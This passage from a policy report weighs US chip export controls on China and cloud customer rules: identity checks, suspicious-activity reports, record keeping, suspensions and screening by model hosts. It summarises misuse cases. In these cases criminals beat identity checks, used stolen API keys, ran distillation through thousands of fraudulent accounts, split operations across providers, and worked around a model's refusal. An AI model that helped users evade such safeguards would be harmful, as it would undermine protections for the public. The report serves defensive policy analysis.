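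This kind of target fits a frontier-relative goal well. By the formula above, holding the ratio at 10 to 1 would keep China about ten months behind, as long as methods and training runs kept improving at the same rates. China's allowance would grow with American computing power, so BIS would not have to keep predicting which chips will count as advanced the next year.

However, the target means little unless it counts the chips that Chinese developers rent. ChinaTalk puts China's total, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide. That leaves about 17 million for everyone else, a ratio of 6 to 1. Counting the rented chips for the rest of the world instead raises the ratio to 10 to 1. Both ratios overstate the American advantage because not all the other chips are American, but an official who ignored rentals could believe that the 10 to 1 target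 had been met when Chinese developers were using far more chips than that ratio implies.

The other quantities are hard to measure too. AI Frontiers notes that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year, so one error could lead the government to wrongly approve or block a year of orders. Because chips last for several years, the effects would continue after the estimate was corrected. KYC records from cloud providers would at least replace the worst guess in the calculation, the number of chips Chinese companies rent.

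### Who bears the costs

Nscale's $3 billion of agreements and Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan suggest how much revenue is at stake. NVIDIA earns money from these deals when the operator buys its chips. These totals overstate the loss from a cutoff, because operators can offer the same chips to other customers. But an operator that built a large site for one Chinese tenant may have to accept a lower price or wait for a new tenant while it repays its loans.

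American cloud companies lose Chinese customers above the threshold, but they are exempt from the new licence for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which may help them win other customers from local competitors. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the largest of these companies are investing more than $21 billion in the three countries.

The chip industry's main long-term worry is that customers will switch to foreign suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, warned that the AI Diffusion Rule's complicated limits would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier and push customers towards less advanced systems. It noted that Alibaba and Huawei were expanding their cloud businesses abroad. The association's members profit from chip exports, but the budget changes at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are the reaction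 it predicted.

How much the November rule adds to this trend is uncertain. Beijing was already urging companies to buy domestic chips before BIS acted, and it has held up imports of American ones. SMIC is almost at full capacity, so extra orders can't increase chip output much for now, though over several years they could help pay for new factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that industry insiders expect short-term disruption, the extent of which will depend on enforcement and domestic capacity.

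A Chinese customer cannot get around the rule just by moving to a foreign cloud, because a Japanese or British provider needs a licence for the same American chips. The provider would have to use non-American chips, and Chinese chipmakers have few to spare for data centres abroad while their customers at home are waiting. This shortage protects the rule for now, but that protection would end if Huawei began exporting in volume.

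Southeast Asian governments, which the United States depends on for enforcement, may be less willing to help after the halt in shipments. Their operators and banks bear much of the burden of a policy meant to preserve an American lead, and some of the delayed servers were for customers with no connection to China. BIS can refuse a shipment on its own, but it needs Malaysia's cooperation to inspect a data centre in Johor and check whether ByteDance is now using chips bought for a local bank.

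## What can cloud rules do about small-scale misuse?

Cloud rules can help the police catch careless attackers and can cut off known ones, but they can't reliably stop a careful group from renting a few chips. A size threshold does little against a group that needs only 8 or 32 H100s, so a government would have to rely on measures that apply to customers of any size. Companies that host AI models can do more than companies that rent out servers, because they see what their users ask for.

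### Identity checks for every customer

The identity checks in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, however small. In practice, providers would probably have had to check Americans too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and web-hosting companies, pointed out that a provider can't be confident a customer is American without checking.

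Cloud providers already do some screening, as *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) describes. They compare a new customer's IP address, location, email domain and payment details, and ask for more information if something looks wrong. Some ask the customer to hold an identity document up to a camera. Providers rarely pay another company for a full identity check. Identifying every customer would require thorough checks even of those who raise no suspicion.

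Such checks would stop people who simply sign up with an invented name, but more skilled criminals can get around them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, defeated the automated identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later. The criminal also lured people to fake verification pages, where they completed a real identity check and the criminal took over the session. These methods could work against a cloud provider too. Criminals can also buy access to someone else's cloud account, often one the owner no longer uses, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*.

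NSTAC, a panel of technology executives that advises the president, reached a similar conclusion in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). It thought identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers, because the most dangerous ones are also the best at posing as Americans. But the panel acknowledged that it had seen no rigorous study of the trade-offs. Its members also had a commercial interest in the answer. Amazon's chief security officer was one of the lead authors, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

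Estimates of the cost of checking a customer differ by more than a factor of ten. The Commerce Department expected a check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. It put the total at up to $170 million a year for as many as 1,837 providers and resellers, according to DataBreachToday, or about $93,000 each. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. A provider with a million customers would spend $39 million at the Commerce Department's estimate and at least $500 million at the banks' figures.

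The two figures cover different work, though. As Kelly and Saade explain, a bank's KYC duties include assessing how risky a customer is and monitoring the account while it stays open. The Commerce Department mainly wanted providers to identify customers when they signed up. For an ordinary person with a passport, the cost is probably much closer to $39 than to $4,500.

### Objections to checking everyone

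The main privacy objection is that providers would accumulate a lot of sensitive data. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) says they would have to keep details such as names, addresses, card numbers, phone numbers and IP addresses, and warns of breaches. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) adds that sharing this information would create further risks. NSTAC heard that people living under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their own security services would obtain the data. European governments might also regard a rule aimed at foreigners as American surveillance.

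Supporters reply that other industries accept such duties. A senior Biden administration official told The Record that responsible companies usually know who their customers are, particularly if those customers could abuse the service. Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official, said the equivalent rules had cost banks billions. He thought national security might justify a similar expense in the cloud, but wanted to know whether a cheaper method that intruded less on privacy could work as well.

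These replies deal with cost better than with privacy. A government could help more by limiting the checks to customers who rent AI chips, which would address the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's fear that the 2024 definition could cover ordinary blogging platforms. Even Egan and Heim, who want KYC screening for the largest customers, oppose monitoring the computing behind every AI model because they think it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

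### Reports of suspicious activity

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. A similar law could require cloud providers to report suspicious customers. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and studies by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, describe the results of the bank requirement. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the group's figures for staff time.

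| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025 | 4.8 million | FinCEN |
| Routine reports of large cash transactions | 21.5 million | FinCEN |
| New criminal investigations by the tax agency (IRS) that began with a report of any kind | 11.7% | FinCEN |
| New IRS criminal investigations whose main subject had at least one report | 88.6% | FinCEN |
| Active FBI investigations of international terrorism with a link to reports | 15.1% | FinCEN |
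| Suspicious-activity reports that led to any follow-up, out of 640,000 filed in 2017 | About 4% | Bank Policy Institute |
| Staff time for each suspicious-activity report | 21.4 hours, against an official estimate of 2 | Banking Exchange |

Bank reports seldom start an investigation, but investigators often find one about a person they already suspect. The 88.6 percent figure overstates the reports' usefulness, because anyone who handles a lot of cash will have routine reports on file. Two-thirds of the subjects of IRS investigations had a routine report. Nobody has a full count of the reports' benefits. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, has recommended that the Justice Department work out how to collect data on the outcomes of investigations across the government.

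The 4 percent figure suggests that false alarms are common. Investigators did nothing with the other 96 percent of reports, though some may have concerned real criminals whom the police had no time to pursue. Reviewing the reports also takes staff. The IRS takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts, and these teams meet regularly to pick out the useful reports. A cloud scheme would need reviewers who also understood AI, hacking and biology.

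The 4.8 million reports filed in 2025 would have occupied about 50,000 people full time if each took 21.4 hours, or closer to 5,000 by the official estimate. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues for abolishing the system. Anthony cites an estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance, and calculates that reports started only about 275 IRS investigations in 2025. Including investigations that began with a routine cash report would raise the count to about 308, and neither figure covers cases opened by other agencies. The FBI, for example, arrested 5,957 people with some connection to bank reports. Still, the cost is high for a system that starts so few known cases.

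Banks also have an incentive to file too many reports, because missing a criminal can bring a large penalty while an unnecessary report takes only staff time. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to lead to more reports, but not necessarily better ones. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks concentrate on higher-risk customers.

Cloud rental differs from banking in several ways. A bank sees who sent money, who received it and how much, and in money laundering the transfer is itself part of the crime. A cloud provider sees how many chip-hours a customer uses but not their purpose. It could report a stolen credit card or an account that resembles one it has already banned, but those are signs of fraud and reveal little about what the chips are doing. NSTAC received no information on which activities in the cloud would be suspicious enough to report.

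Launderers also tend to use banks repeatedly, which gives the banks many chances to notice a pattern, whereas a small group might rent a server only once. Banks work under international standards that the G7 countries began to develop in 1989, and FinCEN exchanges information with a network of 182 national agencies. A cloud scheme would start without comparable standards or a comparable network.

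### Records for use after an attack

Since bank reports mostly help with people already under suspicion, a cloud rule could skip mass reporting and just require providers to keep customer records. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server could then ask the provider who paid for the server.

An investigator who finds a malicious server needs the customer's verified name and address, which a cloud rule could require providers to record. Anthony recounts how a former FinCEN director discovered that the FBI was using bank reports to look up the same details about suspects. Anthony criticizes this use, comparing the database to a phone book, and also objects that the police can search the reports without a warrant. A cloud rule could avoid the second problem by leaving the records with the provider until the police obtained a warrant.

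FinCEN already runs targeted searches through banks. Investigators submit the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and banks look for matching accounts. In fiscal year 2025, requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches, about nine each. A cloud version could ask every provider whether a suspect's name, payment card or IP address belonged to a customer, even one renting a single server. Because it would start with a suspect, the search would produce far fewer false alarms than screening a million customers by their behaviour. It would also be fairly cheap, since providers already keep billing records.

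These records would be most useful against careless people, and Anthropic's cases include plenty of them. A French-speaking criminal used ten rented Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys left in the code. The criminal also exposed the IP address of a server used in the operation. A French advertising agency set up about 70 fake news sites on shared infrastructure, which let Anthropic link them all to one account. Anthropic also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company.

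These examples show that some people who can run a serious operation still make basic mistakes. They don't show how common such carelessness is, because careful attackers are less likely to appear among solved cases. Companies told NSTAC that nobody had proved identity records help with investigations after an attack. The records would at least survive if an attacker abandoned an account before anyone could investigate it, as many attackers do.

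The prospect of being caught may deter an ordinary criminal who expects to keep working for years, but it is less likely to deter a hacker protected by their government or a group willing to die in its attack. Identifying the people who released a pathogen wouldn't undo the harm, though it might lead the police to accomplices or prevent another attack. Rental records could help more if the police already suspected a plot and the records showed that a suspect had rented AI chips.

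### Suspending an account

Banking offers a rough measure of what a provider could achieve by quickly ending a malicious customer's rental. FinCEN runs a programme that works with foreign governments to freeze money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen money to the programme, and its partners froze half of it.

Cloud attackers can move just as quickly. In one case, Anthropic found that criminals began stealing a software company's data in bulk within hours of entering its systems. Suspension is more useful against a long campaign, such as hundreds of AI agents searching for flaws for weeks. It does little against a group that already has the instructions it wanted. A suspended customer can also download the same open-weight model again and rent chips from another company.

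To make that second step harder, Kelly and Saade propose a consortium in which providers warn one another about abusive accounts and train shared detection software without pooling their customers' data. In their work, which Microsoft partly funded, they present the consortium as a better use of money than identity checks at sign-up. It would address a weakness that one participant in their discussions described: attackers now spread small jobs over several clouds, so that no company sees enough to recognise them.

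Mistaken suspensions could seriously harm innocent customers. NSTAC found that providers have little legal protection if they shut down a legitimate business by mistake. It also heard that some companies, particularly smaller ones, avoid looking for abuse because finding it could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity. A law could protect providers that act in good faith and give customers a quick way to appeal.

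### What hosts of AI models can do

A government could require companies that host models to screen users' requests, refuse dangerous ones, keep records and report serious threats to the police. The rule could cover developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI as well as companies that host others' open-weight models. Screening would catch people whose requests reveal their plans, even if they use very little computing power.

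The developers' published accounts of misuse give some idea of how well this works. Anthropic has described cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, data theft and propaganda. It can sometimes stop a propaganda campaign before the campaign finds an audience, because the people running it use Claude to plan and write the material. The French agency's fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles, but few real readers seem to have responded to the ones Anthropic examined. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to help a Russian propagandist name real people as militants, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

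Hackers often did a lot of damage before Anthropic stopped them. One politically motivated person broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. A group with apparent ties to Russian intelligence used Claude to help steal hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful hacking tasks.

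Stolen access keys are a particular problem for hosts. These keys let a program use a paid account, so an attacker's requests appear to come from the account's owner. The political hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys. Checking the owner's identity doesn't help here, so the host has to notice that the requests have changed.

An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. That campaign was large enough to leave a pattern across accounts, but a small group asking a few hundred questions might not leave one.

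OpenAI has found that attackers also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that resumed using ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese propagandist who also used more than one model. Each host sees only its own part of such an operation, and that part may look harmless.

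None of these accounts gives a detection rate. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't count the attackers they missed. Some detections also depend on luck or outside help, as when Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative group. A legal duty would be easier to judge if hosts had to let independent testers pose as attackers and report how many got through.

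Screening requests can also burden ordinary users. It may block a biologist's legitimate question, and a person with a private problem may not want a company to keep a record of it.

### Moving out of reach

People can avoid cloud rules by buying their own chips. A desktop computer can run a small model, but Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, which would cost $800,000 to buy at an assumed price of $25,000 each, or less than $4,000 to rent for a day. Cloud rules can therefore take away an attacker's cheapest way to run such a large model, although this will matter less as smaller models improve.

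Other attackers would rent abroad. Several experts warned NSTAC that identity checks would push attackers towards uncooperative foreign providers, whose records American police could not get with a domestic court order. But a cluster of 32 H100s is harder to find for rent than an ordinary web server, and the United States has some control over who gets the chips. BIS already requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their remote users, and it could attach similar conditions to other exports.

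Hijacking other people's machines is more useful for hiding where an attack comes from than for running AI. Kelly and Saade mention a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices operated by Chinese state hackers. Such devices don't have the memory to run a large model.

The black market is also risky for attackers. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' passwords. Each extra step takes attackers time and gives them another chance to make a mistake. That could prevent many ordinary crimes, even though some attackers would get through. It is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

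A group that runs a model on its own computer never deals with a cloud provider. Developers can still limit which models such a group can get by withholding weights, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences.
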